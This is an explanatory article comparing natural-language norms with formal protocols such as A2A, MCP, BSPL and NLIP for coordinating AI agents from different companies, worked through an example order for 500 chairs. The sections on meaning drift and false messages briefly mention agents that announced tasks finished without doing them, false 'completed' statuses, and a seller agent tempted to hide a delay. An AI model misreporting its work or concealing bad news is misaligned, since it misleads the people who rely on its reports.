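# Natural-language norms and formal protocols for coordinating AI agents

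## What it means for AI agents to coordinate by convention or by protocol

An AI agent is a program that takes actions and exchanges messages to complete a task. Most new agents run on a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes ordinary text, and their developers connect them to tools such as a web browser, a database or a company's ordering system. Companies increasingly let these agents deal with agents that other companies built. Agents that work together need a shared way to coordinate. They can rely on conventions expressed in ordinary language, as two office workers do over email, or their developers can adopt a formal protocol, which fixes in advance the messages an agent may send and what each must contain. Many systems use both.

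### An order for 500 chairs

Suppose a conference company needs 500 chairs delivered by 1 March. Its purchasing agent contacts a furniture maker's sales agent. Different firms built the two agents on different models, and the agents have never dealt with each other.

The agents have four things to settle. First, the seller needs to know that the message really comes from the conference company's agent, and that this agent may spend the company's money. Second, they need to be clear about what the buyer asked for, since "by 1 March" could mean the day the chairs leave the factory or the day they arrive. Third, they need a way to tell when they have agreed, since "That should be fine" might be a promise or only a forecast. Fourth, they need to know what happens on failure. If the seller's agent learns on 20 February that only 400 chairs will be ready, does it have to tell the buyer, how soon,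 and may the buyer then cancel?

Inside one company, an engineer could avoid most of this by installing the same code at both ends. That isn't possible here because the agents are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in model, developer, owner or software, and neither can inspect the other's workings. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, calls a channel "uncontrolled" if a party cannot run its own code on the other's machines, cannot force the other's model to write in a given format, or does not know beforehand which model the other side uses. The chair order meets all three conditions. The buyer can propose a notation but cannot make the seller's agent decode it as intended.

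The same text can have a different token count for the agent that sends it and the agent that receives it, because LLMs split text into tokens, the units vendors bill by, and each vendor splits it differently. Lee wrote 198 items in both English and a compressed notation. The compressed versions took 5.6% more tokens than the English for Anthropic's model and 9.5% fewer for DeepSeek's.

### Conventions and norms

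Without shared code or a common owner, the two agents have to fall back on expectations about each other. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention, published in 1969, on situations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates them with two people who want to dine together and do not mind at which of two restaurants, so long as both pick the same one. The date in the chair order has the same structure. Written as 01/03, the deadline is 1 March to a British reader and 3 January to an American one. Neither company cares which order the other uses, but both lose if the orders differ. With 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch (the buyer's payoff first):

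| | Seller reads day first | Seller reads month first |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer writes day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer writes month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lewis's definition concerns a regularity *R* in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. *R* is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone follows *R*;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
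3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants *R* to be universal, provided at least all but one follow it;
5. everyone would want some rival regularity *R′*, incompatible with *R*, to be universal on the same proviso.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions. The fourth condition makes a convention self-sustaining, since nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. The fifth makes it arbitrary, because another rule would also have worked. The definition doesn't require an explicit agreement. Prisoners of war, for example, have settled on cigarettes as money with no one directing them, and researchers have used an experiment called the naming game to test whether LLM agents converge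 in a similar way.

Date order is an easy case because nobody profits from breaking it. The late chairs are a harder case because a seller's agent that reports the shortfall on 20 February may lose the sale, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. The buyer's agent may have a similar reason to hide that the conference is in doubt. Each side does best if it hides its own bad news while the other is candid, but both do better if both are candid than if both hide theirs.

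The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, reserves the term "social norm" for such mixed-motive situations. On her account, a rule is a norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it, and are perhaps ready to punish a breach (a normative expectation). The punishments are informal, such as gossip, open censure or ostracism. Members who lose these expectations no longer prefer to follow the rule, so a norm can exist even when most members have stopped following it because they have lost confidence in one another.

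Lewis argued that a convention tends to become a norm, since people reproach or distrust anyone they see break it. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, replied that this need not happen, because rational agents could keep up a convention without thinking that anyone ought to follow it. Software agents might behave this way. For example, an agent that writes dates with the day first need not reproach or distrust another agent that doesn't.

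Bicchieri's account does not depend on conscious deliberation, so it may apply to programs even though it may seem odd to say they have expectations and preferences. She points to a tradition that treats a belief or preference as a disposition to act a certain way in the right circumstances. On that reading, an experimenter can test an agent by changing what it observes other agents doing and checking whether its own behavior changes.

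A natural-language norm is a convention or norm that agents state, learn or apply in ordinary language, with no definition that software could check. One example is "Tell the buyer promptly if delivery will be late." An LLM can act on that sentence even though it doesn't specify how many hours "promptly" allows.

### A protocol is a convention written down

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol in computing as a formal set of rules that specifies the format, sequence and meaning of the messages that programs exchange. A formal protocol for agents is a published set of such rules that defines the permitted messages, their fields and their order or dependencies exactly enough for software to check compliance. Much of the checking relies on a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must have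 and the type of each, such as a whole number or a date.

Two protocols matter most here. Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, connects LLM applications to outside data sources and tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), created by Google, lets agents from different makers find one another and delegate tasks. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP and orders ingredients from suppliers' agents through A2A. The chair buyer could divide its work between the two protocols in the same way. A2A assumes that agents are heterogeneous, and an agent using it cannot see another's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

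A protocol is itself a convention. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's standards, but *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) says the IETF does not try to mandate or police their use. A standard describes how to do something for whoever wants to do it that way, and companies adopt one largely because others have.

A2A fits Lewis's conditions well. Each agent publishes a file describing itself at a fixed address, so that others can find it. The maintainers changed the file's name from "agent.json" to "agent-card.json" in July 2025, but either name works as long as everyone looks for the same one. Agents could also coordinate through a different protocol. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several competing or overlapping ones, from IBM, Cisco and others.

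Writing the convention down makes breaches detectable. If an agent sends a message about an A2A task that has already ended, the protocol prescribes a named error, so no one has to judge whether the sender broke a rule. But detection is narrower than enforcement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that A2A records the state of each task but cannot attach obligations to the legal person behind each agent. If the seller's agent marks the chair order as "completed" and the chairs never arrive, the buyer must seek a remedy outside the protocol.

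### Delivery, form and meaning

Whether software can detect an error in an exchange between agents depends on which part of the exchange goes wrong. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides agent communication into three layers, which are delivery, form and meaning (in the paper's terms, communication, syntactic and semantic). Delivery succeeds when the message arrives whole, in order and unaltered. Form is right when the message has the expected fields, with values of the expected types. Meaning is right when both agents take the message to ask for the same thing.

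A message can succeed at the first two layers, delivery and form, and fail at the third, meaning. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to book a flight to Springfield. The text arrives intact and the software parses it, but it could refer to Springfield in Illinois or in Massachusetts. A human travel agent would ask which. Of the 18 protocols they compared, most handled delivery and form fairly well, but only a few, including A2A, explicitly supported asking for clarification. MCP offered little or no support for meaning. The researchers assigned these coarse grades mainly from the published specifications, so the grades show what designers provided for, not how often agents misunderstand each other in use. Some agent languages that predate LLMs did try to define meaning formally.

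### The same order written three ways

The chair order can leave more or less of its content to prose. At one end it is an ordinary message:

> Hello, I'm the purchasing agent for the conference company. We need 500 of your stacking chairs delivered to our warehouse by 1 March. Can you do that?

The buyer's agent could instead put the prose inside a structured wrapper. The example below uses JSON, a common text format for labelled data:

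```json
{
  "sender": "buyer-agent",
  "task": "T-1001",
  "status": "submitted",
  "text": "We need 500 of your stacking chairs delivered to our warehouse by 1 March. Can you do that?"
}
```

The envelope is the structured outer part of the message, with its sender, task number and status, and the content is what the message conveys inside it. Here the content is in a free-text field, a slot that can hold any ordinary-language text.

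Or the agent could give every element of the order a typed field of its own:

```json
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "sender": "buyer-agent",
  "task": "T-1001",
  "item": "CHAIR-220",
  "quantity": 500,
  "deliver_by": "2027-03-01",
  "deliver_to": "WAREHOUSE-3"
}
```

The table shows what a machine can check in each version, where "check" means that an ordinary program returns the same verdict every time. An LLM's reading of the first message doesn't count as a check, because the other company's model may interpret the message differently, even though an LLM will nearly always find the number 500 correctly. For the typed version, the table assumes that the schema also defines replies of the types "accept", "reject" and "delay".

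| The agents must settle | Free prose | Prose in an envelope | Typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Nothing in the text itself | The sender field is present and matches the login | The same |
| What the buyer asked for | Nothing | Some text is present and belongs to task T-1001 | The item is in the catalogue, the quantity is a whole number, the date is real and in the future |
| What counts as agreement | Nothing | The status has changed to a permitted value | An "accept" reply repeats the same item, quantity and date |
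| What happens on failure | Nothing | The status reads "failed"; the reason is prose | A "delay" reply carries a new date |

Real protocols allow several of these forms. An A2A message consists of parts, which Ghumare says can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. One of the sample requests that Ghumare reproduces is a plain sentence asking for a route to an airport that avoids tolls. MCP requests have more structure but can still contain free text. An example in Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) calls a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters". The schema can require that argument to be text, but it can't determine whether the caller meant the animals or a sports team of that name.

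The typed chair order has similar gaps. A format check won't catch the error if the buyer wanted 50 chairs and its agent wrote 500. The field name "deliver_by" doesn't specify whether the chairs must have reached the warehouse by that date or only left the factory. The schema's designer can add an explanatory note, but it will be in English, and each company's developers or models will have to interpret it. Typed fields reduce the need for interpretation, sometimes greatly, but don't eliminate it.

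Agents can also agree on a message format without agreeing on a deal. Lee had pairs of agents negotiate their own shorthand for messages, then bargain over a purchase with five points to settle. In the main pairing, of a small OpenAI model with a small Google one, the agents agreed on a schema in 121 of 135 conversations but closed the purchase in only 9. These figures somewhat overstate the failure, because Lee built some of the cases so that no deal could satisfy both sides, and both models ran with their reasoning switched off.

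## The case for formal protocols

Computer scientists Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and Samuel Christie have made the most developed case for formal protocols, in work that began before LLMs. In a message to a web agents group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, Chopra (2025) wrote that natural language "is good for human-agent interactions" but formal representations "are better between agents". He added that agents' messages have effects in the world, such as a booked flight, and that formal machinery can guide what an agent sends. He also urged the group not to repeat the mistakes of KQML and FIPA ACL, two agent languages of the 1990s. Both gave every message a fixed format, which was evidently not enough on its own.

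### Labels defined by private beliefs

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme of the late 1980s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later developed its own agent communication language, FIPA ACL. The designers of both borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a soccer referee, who can make something a foul by saying "foul", which a player cannot do.

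Each message in both languages therefore had a label that stated its purpose, along with its content. Under FIPA's scheme, the chair buyer would send a "request" with the order as its content, the seller might answer with a "propose" that named a price, and either could "inform" the other of a fact.

Each label needs a definition, and FIPA's designers based theirs on the sender's mental state. Roughly, an agent could "inform" another that the chairs were in stock only if it believed that they were, did not think the other already believed it, and intended the other to believe it. In 1998 Singh objected that nobody can check such conditions. The buyer can't look inside the seller's agent. Even a programmer who has the code may not find anything in it that counts as a belief, because most programs don't store beliefs as such. When a deal goes wrong, a standard ought to let the parties work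 out whose agent broke the rules, and they can't do that if the rules concern private states.

The conditions also ruled out ordinary statements. A seller who closes a negotiation with "So the price is $5" tells the buyer something both already know, which the definition of "inform" forbids. The definitions also assumed that agents were sincere, a more serious problem for commerce. In practice, KQML split into dialects, and its users replaced most labels with variants of one, "tell". Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) note in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that JADE, a toolkit for building agents, adopted FIPA's labels but not their definitions.

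Singh proposed to define a message by the public commitment it creates. A winning bidder at an auction, for example, owes the price, whatever the bidder privately intended. By 2013 much of the field had accepted this view. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* records many disagreements among nine researchers, but all of them accepted that FIPA's definitions don't suit open systems and that a message's meaning must rest on social notions rather than mental ones.

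Singh also came to reject the short list of labels. In his contribution to that collection, he used the example of a "quote", which reports the last trading price on a stock exchange, is a firm offer in a shop, and gives the bid to beat in an auction. No general label such as "inform" covers all of these, so he wanted each trade or community to define its own messages. In *Ahoy*, Joshi, Singh and Chopra similarly criticize A2A, which in their view has a single label, "delegate", even though one independent company can't simply delegate a task to another. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because although A2A doesn't define offers and acceptances, its messages can contain structured data that companies could use to define their own.

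### The chair order in BSPL

*Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). In BSPL, a designer lists the roles, the messages and each message's fields, and marks whether the sender must already have a field's value or supplies a new one. The protocol below adapts the Purchase example from *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) to the chair order by adding a quantity and a date.

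```
ChairPurchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out quantity,
             out deliver_by, out price, out decision

  Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item, out quantity, out deliver_by]
  Seller -> Buyer: Quote[in ID key, in item, in quantity, in deliver_by, out price]
  Buyer -> Seller: Buy[in ID key, in item, in quantity, in deliver_by, in price, out decision]
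  Buyer -> Seller: Reject[in ID key, in price, out decision]
}
```

The "parameters" line lists the values that a finished purchase will have produced. In the messages, three words do the work:

- **in**: the sender must already have this value, from a message it sent or received earlier, and copies it.
- **out**: the sender sets this value now, which it may do only if it has not yet seen a value for the field in this order.
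- **key**: this value identifies the order, and within one order every other field can have only one value.

Suppose the seller asks $20,000 for the 500 chairs. Each message then draws on what its sender already has:

| Message | Values the sender must have | Values the sender sets |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | T-1001, CHAIR-220, 500, 2027-03-01 |
| Quote | T-1001, CHAIR-220, 500, 2027-03-01 | $20,000 |
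| Buy | All five values above | "accepted" |
| Reject | T-1001, $20,000 | "rejected" |

The buyer can't accept a price that the seller hasn't quoted. "Buy" has the price marked "in", so the buyer needs a price for T-1001 on record before sending it. Only "Quote", which the seller sends, can set that price. Quotes come before purchases without a separate rule, because the order follows from who needs which value. A buyer running rogue software could still send a "Buy" with an invented price, but the seller would see the breach at once because it never set a price.

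The key also prevents the seller from changing the item in an order. If the seller quotes for T-1001 but names CHAIR-230, the quote is invalid because the item in that order is already CHAIR-220. The same quote under a new number, T-1002, would not necessarily conflict with anything. The seller also can't send two quotes with different prices under one key, as *Tosca* (2017) points out for a similar protocol. This makes haggling awkward, and a designer who wanted to allow it would have to give each quote its own key. Similarly, "Buy" and "Reject" both set "decision", so once the buyer has sent one, it can't send the other.

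### Messages in any order

Most earlier protocol languages specify a sequence of messages. Singh (2025) argues in his course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, that this approach comes from programming a single computer, where one part of a program directs another. But one company can't tell another company's agent what to do next.

In the chair purchase, the dependencies leave only one sensible sequence. Chopra and colleagues give a looser protocol with three messages, in which the buyer requests an item, the seller ships it and the buyer pays. Shipping and paying each depend only on the order number and the item, so the seller may ship first, the buyer may pay first, or both may act at once. The payment can also arrive before the request, and the seller can still ship because the payment contains the order number and the item. When each sending and each receipt is counted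 as an event, the software finds 12 complete sequences, all valid.

This makes the protocol robust on a bad connection, where messages may arrive late, out of order or twice. A duplicate does no harm because it adds no new value. A lost message is harder to handle, because a seller that has shipped and heard nothing can't tell whether the payment was lost or the buyer never sent it. Chopra and colleagues let the developer state a policy for such cases, such as having the agent send a daily reminder until the payment arrives or it has sent five.

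Because a BSPL protocol is precise, software can check it for faults before anyone builds an agent. A program called Tango checks whether a protocol is safe, meaning that no run can give a field two values, and live, meaning that every run can reach completion. To demonstrate the checks, Chopra and colleagues put one error in the looser protocol. The shipping message should set the "status" field, but in the faulty version it sets "paid", which the payment message also sets. Tango reported that "status" never receives a value, so no purchase can finish, and that a buyer and seller who act at the same time can both set "paid". A human reader might well miss one wrong word, and a program would have no exact rules to check if the protocol were described only in prose.

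Tango checks the protocol as its designer wrote it. A protocol can be safe and live but lack a message that the business needs, such as a way to report a delay in the chair purchase above.

### A promise that software can follow

So far the rules cover what each agent may send. They don't settle whether the seller's quote binds it, and a quote of the stock-exchange kind would give the buyer nothing to rely on. For this the designers attach a commitment to the message. As Chopra and colleagues defined it in 2013, a commitment has four parts: a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about a consequent if an antecedent comes true. For the chairs, one could write it as

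C(seller, buyer, *buyer accepts the quote*, *500 chairs reach the warehouse by 1 March*).

Agents create, discharge or delegate a commitment only by explicit communication, which sets it apart from obligations in general. Its history in the chair order runs as follows:

| Event | The seller's commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller sends "Quote" | Created: it will deliver if the buyer accepts |
| The buyer sends "Buy" | Detached: it now owes delivery outright, and the buyer owes $20,000 |
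| A message by 1 March confirms delivery | Discharged |
| 1 March ends without one | Violated |

The last two rows need a delivery message, which the four-message protocol lacks. *Programming for Autonomy* (Chopra and Singh, 2020) uses a version of Purchase with messages for payment and delivery. Checking a commitment then means searching stored messages. The tool Cupid turns a commitment into a database query, so a company could list every order with a "Buy" but no timely delivery.

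While the "Buy" message is in transit, the buyer's records show that the seller owes delivery, but the seller's records don't. Singh and Chopra (2009), in *Programming MAS*, require whichever party learns of a change first to notify the other immediately. For example, the buyer must tell the seller when it has met the condition, and the seller must do the same when it has delivered.

Commitments can also deal with part of the problem of the late chairs. The designers could add a promise to warn the buyer of any delay. The promise would need a public trigger, such as a stock report due every Friday. It couldn't fall due when the seller's agent learns of the shortfall on 20 February, because it would then depend on the agent's private state, which Singh objected to. Singh treated sincerity in the same way in 1998. His sample rules required a seller to quote the same price to every buyer within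 a set period, which the buyers can check by comparing notes. This public rule covers less than the sincerity requirement it replaces, because a seller could quote everyone the same price and still hide that it has no chairs.

### Does meaning drift when agents write prose?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a more recent argument, specific to LLMs, in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* An LLM processes its task as long lists of numbers, and to send a message, an agent must turn this internal state, *h*, into a sentence. Many different states produce the same sentence, so the receiver can only estimate *h*, and its estimate, *ĥ*, will almost always differ from *h*. If the receiver acts on its estimate and describes the result to a third agent, that message adds another error to the first. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared gaps between *h* and *ĥ* over all rounds and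 argue that the total can't fall to zero while agents rely on ordinary language.

This could happen to the chairs even if each step looks reasonable. The buyer's agent writes that the conference needs them "by the start of March". The seller's sales agent tells its planning agent "early March", the planning agent books the factory for the first week, and the carrier's agent picks the 9th.

But Zhou and colleagues argue for the drift without measuring it. They support the formulas with failures that other researchers reported, such as LLM agents that announced a finished task without having carried it out. Those failures are real, but they don't show that prose was the cause, since an agent can just as easily set a typed status field to "completed". The formula also applies equally to typed messages. A typed purchase order leaves out nearly everything in the sender's internal state, and this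 does no harm as long as both sides agree on the item, quantity, date and price. Zhou and colleagues also favour new models that exchange numerical representations directly, rather than a language like BSPL, and such an exchange would be hard to arrange between heterogeneous agents.

The benefit of a BSPL key is narrower, but it doesn't depend on the formula. If every agent in the chain uses the same protocol and order number, the date stays 2027-03-01 from the first message to the last, because any message with another date is invalid. Experiments are needed to determine whether this raises the share of tasks that agents complete.

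### False messages and vague words

A message can satisfy every rule and still be false. An A2A task can be marked "completed" when the chairs never arrived, and a false delivery report would likewise count as discharging the seller's commitment. The protocol checks messages only against other messages, so it relies on whoever reports the delivery to do so truthfully. A designer can at least choose who that is. In the version of Purchase that Joshi and colleagues use, a separate shipper reports delivery to the buyer, who then confirms completion to the seller. A false delivery report would then have to come from the shipper, which has less to gain from it than the seller does.

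Commitments don't ensure that agents keep them, either. Frank Dignum, one of the nine researchers of 2013, complained that they only move the problem, because nothing in the theory connects what an agent has committed to do with what it then does. Chopra answered that a commitment is meant only to define what others may expect, so that they can tell when an agent has failed. On this view, the agent's owner decides whether it complies, and the surrounding institutions decide whether to punish a breach, which they can't do until a breach has been defined. I think this is right, but it leaves a great deal to the institutions.

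The word "item" can also be unclear. A buyer can use the number CHAIR-220 to identify a chair in one maker's catalogue, but a buyer that wants offers from ten makers has to describe the chair, and the makers may disagree about whether a folding chair fits the description. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, also among the nine, observed that researchers had modelled the purpose of messages but had done little to formalise their content. They suggested shared vocabularies in which software can look up how terms relate. Someone still has to define "stacking chair", and others have to adopt the definition.

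Lorenzo Moriondo, whose questions prompted Chopra's remark to the W3C group, worried mainly about adoption. He wrote that any formal language is an arbitrary choice among many, and that getting an industry to agree on one may cost too much, whereas every company already has natural language. He also doubted that a formal language could capture the nuances that different markets attach to a sale. Some evidence supports him. In 2013, researchers in the field themselves called its impact "somewhat muted" and lamented the lack of working tools.

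Defenders of formal protocols reply that agents can work together only if they share an understanding of what their messages mean, so "there is no alternative to specifying it explicitly", as Chopra and colleagues wrote in 2025. Agents without a formal protocol still need rules, so programmers bury them in each agent's code, where other companies can't read them. Singh proposes that each community define its own terms, using a common procedure to add, narrow or widen them. Furniture makers could then define "stacking chair" without waiting for the rest of commerce.

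The reply's point about buried rules is stronger than its claim that there is no alternative. People share the meanings of most words without having specified them, and LLMs trained on similar text may do so too. Explicit definitions are worth the effort mainly where a misreading would cause serious problems.

### Free choice within the rules

Recent tools let an LLM use its judgment within a fixed protocol by separating what an agent may do from what it chooses to do. Kiko, a programming tool by Christie and colleagues, places software called an adapter between the agent's decision-making and the network. The adapter records every message, works out which messages the agent could validly send next, and offers them as partly completed forms. Once the chair quote arrives, the buyer's agent receives a "Buy" form and a "Reject" form with only the decision left blank. It can choose on any grounds,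 such as price, budget or the seller's reputation. If faulty code fills in both forms, the adapter sends neither.

BSPL is rather low-level, and Chopra and colleagues compare it to assembly language. The "decision" field, for instance, is there mostly to keep "Buy" and "Reject" apart. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) presents a language in which designers state such constraints directly, and software then translates it into BSPL. A "sayso" clause gives a role authority over a field, and can rank several roles. In the paper's purchase example, the buyer outranks the seller on the item and the seller outranks the buyer on the price, so if both try to set the item at once, the buyer's choice stands. A "nono" clause makes two actions mutually exclusive, while "nogo" blocks an action once a different one has occurred.

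Formal protocols can be checked for conflicts that are easy to overlook. If the designer forgets to make accepting and rejecting mutually exclusive, the buyer could accept the chairs, the seller could send instructions to the shipper, and the buyer could then reject the order just as the shipper delivers it. A separate clause rules out rejection combined with delivery, but neither the buyer nor the shipper could know in time that the other was about to act. The check shows that the protocol still allows both to happen.

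In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) applied the approach to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led industry standard for online shopping by agents, which its designers specified with schemas, prose and examples. They rewrote its checkout stage in Langshaw and found an unstated assumption that the shopper's agent waits for a reply before sending its next instruction. Without that wait, an agent might correct an order from 50 chairs to 500 and then complete the purchase, but buy only 50 because the completion arrived first. Their agents also completed checkouts with Google's sample merchant through a translating layer. A company could therefore adopt formal protocols on its own side without asking its partners to change, though the trial was modest, covering only one stage of shopping and a sample merchant.

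In *Ahoy*, Joshi and colleagues have an LLM make the choices. The user states a goal in plain English, Kiko's adapter offers the valid forms, and the model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, picks one and fills it in. Asked to buy a pen, the agent requested quotes, received offers of $5 and $4, and took the cheaper one. In another test, it chose express delivery for a user who wanted delivery as soon as possible and standard delivery for one who wanted the cheapest option. The adapter rejected no messages in the reported runs, including a 20-message run in which the agent played two roles in two protocols at once.

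That record is less impressive than it sounds because the model saw only forms that were already valid. There were also few runs, all of them simple purchases using the same model. Joshi and colleagues leave comparisons with other methods and tests on other vendors' models to future work.

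## The case for natural language and shared norms

Formal protocols work only between companies that have adopted the same message definitions. Supporters of natural language argue that LLMs make much of this prior agreement unnecessary. A model can read an order in a format it has never met, and it can apply an instruction such as "warn the buyer promptly" to events that nobody listed in advance.

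### A model to translate at each end

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) relies on a model's ability to read unfamiliar formats. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a working group that researchers from IBM, Red Hat and several universities formed in June 2024. Ecma International, which also standardizes JavaScript, made it a formal standard in December 2025 with *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025).

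Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, a draft submitted to the IETF that has no formal standing there. They object to the usual way of connecting two systems, in which programmers fix a data structure that both ends must use. If one side upgrades its software and changes the structure, the other side must change too, or the connection breaks. Under NLIP, each side can use any data structure and sends ordinary text, and a model at each end translates between the text and that side's structure.

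In one example, an agent joins a registry, a directory where other agents can look it up. The agent stores its address as a host name and a port number, while the registry stores each address as a single URL.

1. The agent sends the sentence "I am running on host hostname on port 1430".
2. The registrar's model turns the sentence into a URL and stores it.
3. The registrar's owner later installs a new version, which stores a port, a protocol and a host address as separate items.
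4. New agents go on sending the same kind of sentence, and the registrar's model fills in the new structure.

With a fixed format, step 3 would require every agent's owner to change the agent's code. Verma and colleagues compare the translation to two old networking routines that convert numbers between machines that store their bytes in opposite orders. They would still have the IETF decide what information a registration must convey, such as the host, the port, the organization that owns the agent and the provider of its security certificate, but not the form it takes.

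In this example, the agent's sentence leaves out the protocol, such as "http" or "https", that a URL normally begins with. The registrar's model therefore has to guess the protocol or request it even before the upgrade, and the new version only makes the omission visible by giving the protocol its own field. Natural language lets either side change how it stores a fact, but the message still has to include that fact.

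NLIP is also more formal than its name suggests. Every message is a JSON object with three required fields, so the chair order would look like this:

```json
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "We need 500 of your stacking chairs delivered to our warehouse by 1 March. Can you do that?"
}
```

NLIP carries natural-language text in a structured message format. All conforming agents must accept English text, and they may also exchange JSON, images, audio or locations. Changing the format would break old software, as it would in a more detailed protocol, but there is less to change because NLIP defines no tasks, statuses or Agent Cards.

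Readable messages had an unplanned benefit in one trial. In 2025 IBM demonstrated two agents that diagnosed faults in telecoms equipment and talked to each other over NLIP. Xing and colleagues report that the team needed a screen to show an audience what was happening. An older component required a special interface for this, but the team could display the agents' work without another protocol.

### What the move to A2A 1.0 broke

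A2A offers a recent test of the claim that fixed formats break on upgrade. Its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and it differs from version 0.3 in many small ways. These are four of them:

| | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of text | `{"kind": "text", "text": "500 chairs"}` | `{"text": "500 chairs"}` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| The sender's role | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
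| The address on the Agent Card | One `url` field | A list, `supportedInterfaces`, with an address in each entry |

An LLM would have no trouble recognizing that the two forms in each pair mean the same thing, but ordinary code usually does. A program that waits for a status equal to "working" won't recognize "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and one that checks "kind" to identify what it has received will find nothing there. Ghumare notes that the change affects every parser developers had written.

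*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a test of all six pairings of old and new software. The test used a very simple server that only returned a greeting.

| | Server on 0.3 | Server on 1.0, default settings | Server on 1.0, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client on 0.3** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **Client on 1.0** | Works | Works | Works |

The old client downloaded the new Agent Card and failed because it found no top-level "url" field. It stopped before sending any message and returned an error that named the missing field.

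The premise is true, but versioning repairs most of the damage. An A2A client states its version in a header, and a server can list an address for each version on its card. The programme of AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, a conference on agent protocols, describes this as progressive migration "rather than a forced cutover". But compatibility is off by default, and the server's owner has to turn it on in two places. Ghumare adds that the JavaScript library reached 1.0 four months after the specification froze, and that the project's six language libraries are released at different times. The developers of the Java library deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3 in their first 1.0 test release, according to Quarkus, a Java framework. A company whose partners use several programming languages could spend months running both versions, which is the kind of burden NLIP's designers want to avoid.

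However, the failure in the forum test was easy to notice. Someone sees the error, looks up the field and fixes it. A model that mistranslates a sentence may produce a valid record with the wrong value in it. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a set of slides, gives an example in which an agent registers with the words "I am idempotent B running on URI V". Idempotent means that doing an operation twice has the same effect as doing it once, so a client can safely resend a request if it gets no answer. The registrar's model misreads the sentence and stores "False". The registrar then tells the agent what it has stored, and the agent corrects it. Verma and colleagues recommend this step for the same reason, but they don't require it. Without it, the error would stay in the registry. The opposite error would be worse, because a buyer that resent an order to a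 seller wrongly listed as idempotent might have the order filled twice and receive 1,000 chairs.

If the owner replaces the registrar's model, the new model may also handle the same sentence differently, and no version header will show that the model changed.

NLIP's supporters also point to its speed. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, timed NLIP and A2A on a chain of three agents that turns a spoken question into a search of Reddit. On one laptop, handing over to the search agent took about 7 milliseconds with NLIP and 69 with A2A's official library. Nearly all of the difference came from setting up the connection, which in A2A includes fetching the Agent Card. When A2A kept its connections open, NLIP was 2.75 times as fast on that laptop and 1.27 times as fast on a faster one. When the timing included a step that used an LLM, the two were close, at 778 and 859 milliseconds.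 The protocol timings don't measure the effect of using natural language, because they leave out any work by a model. NLIP's design calls for a model at each end, whereas a typed message can be parsed without one. Sinha and colleagues also didn't measure how often the agents understood each other correctly.

### Cases that nobody listed

The other main argument for natural language, which would hold even if no protocol ever changed, is that a protocol's designer has to foresee each event and give it its own message. A designer can add the delay message that the chair purchase protocol lacked. But the protocol would need further messages if the seller had all 500 chairs but 40 had scratched legs, if it could supply the missing 100 in another colour, or if a flood closed the road to the warehouse.

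Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, spelling out each contingency takes time, and a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that human contracts still work because law and culture supply the missing terms. They discuss a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes across a room, because it is rewarded only for carrying them. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around the vase, knowing what the employer would say. They propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. They had in mind a person instructing a machine, but two companies' agents face the same gaps when they deal with each other.

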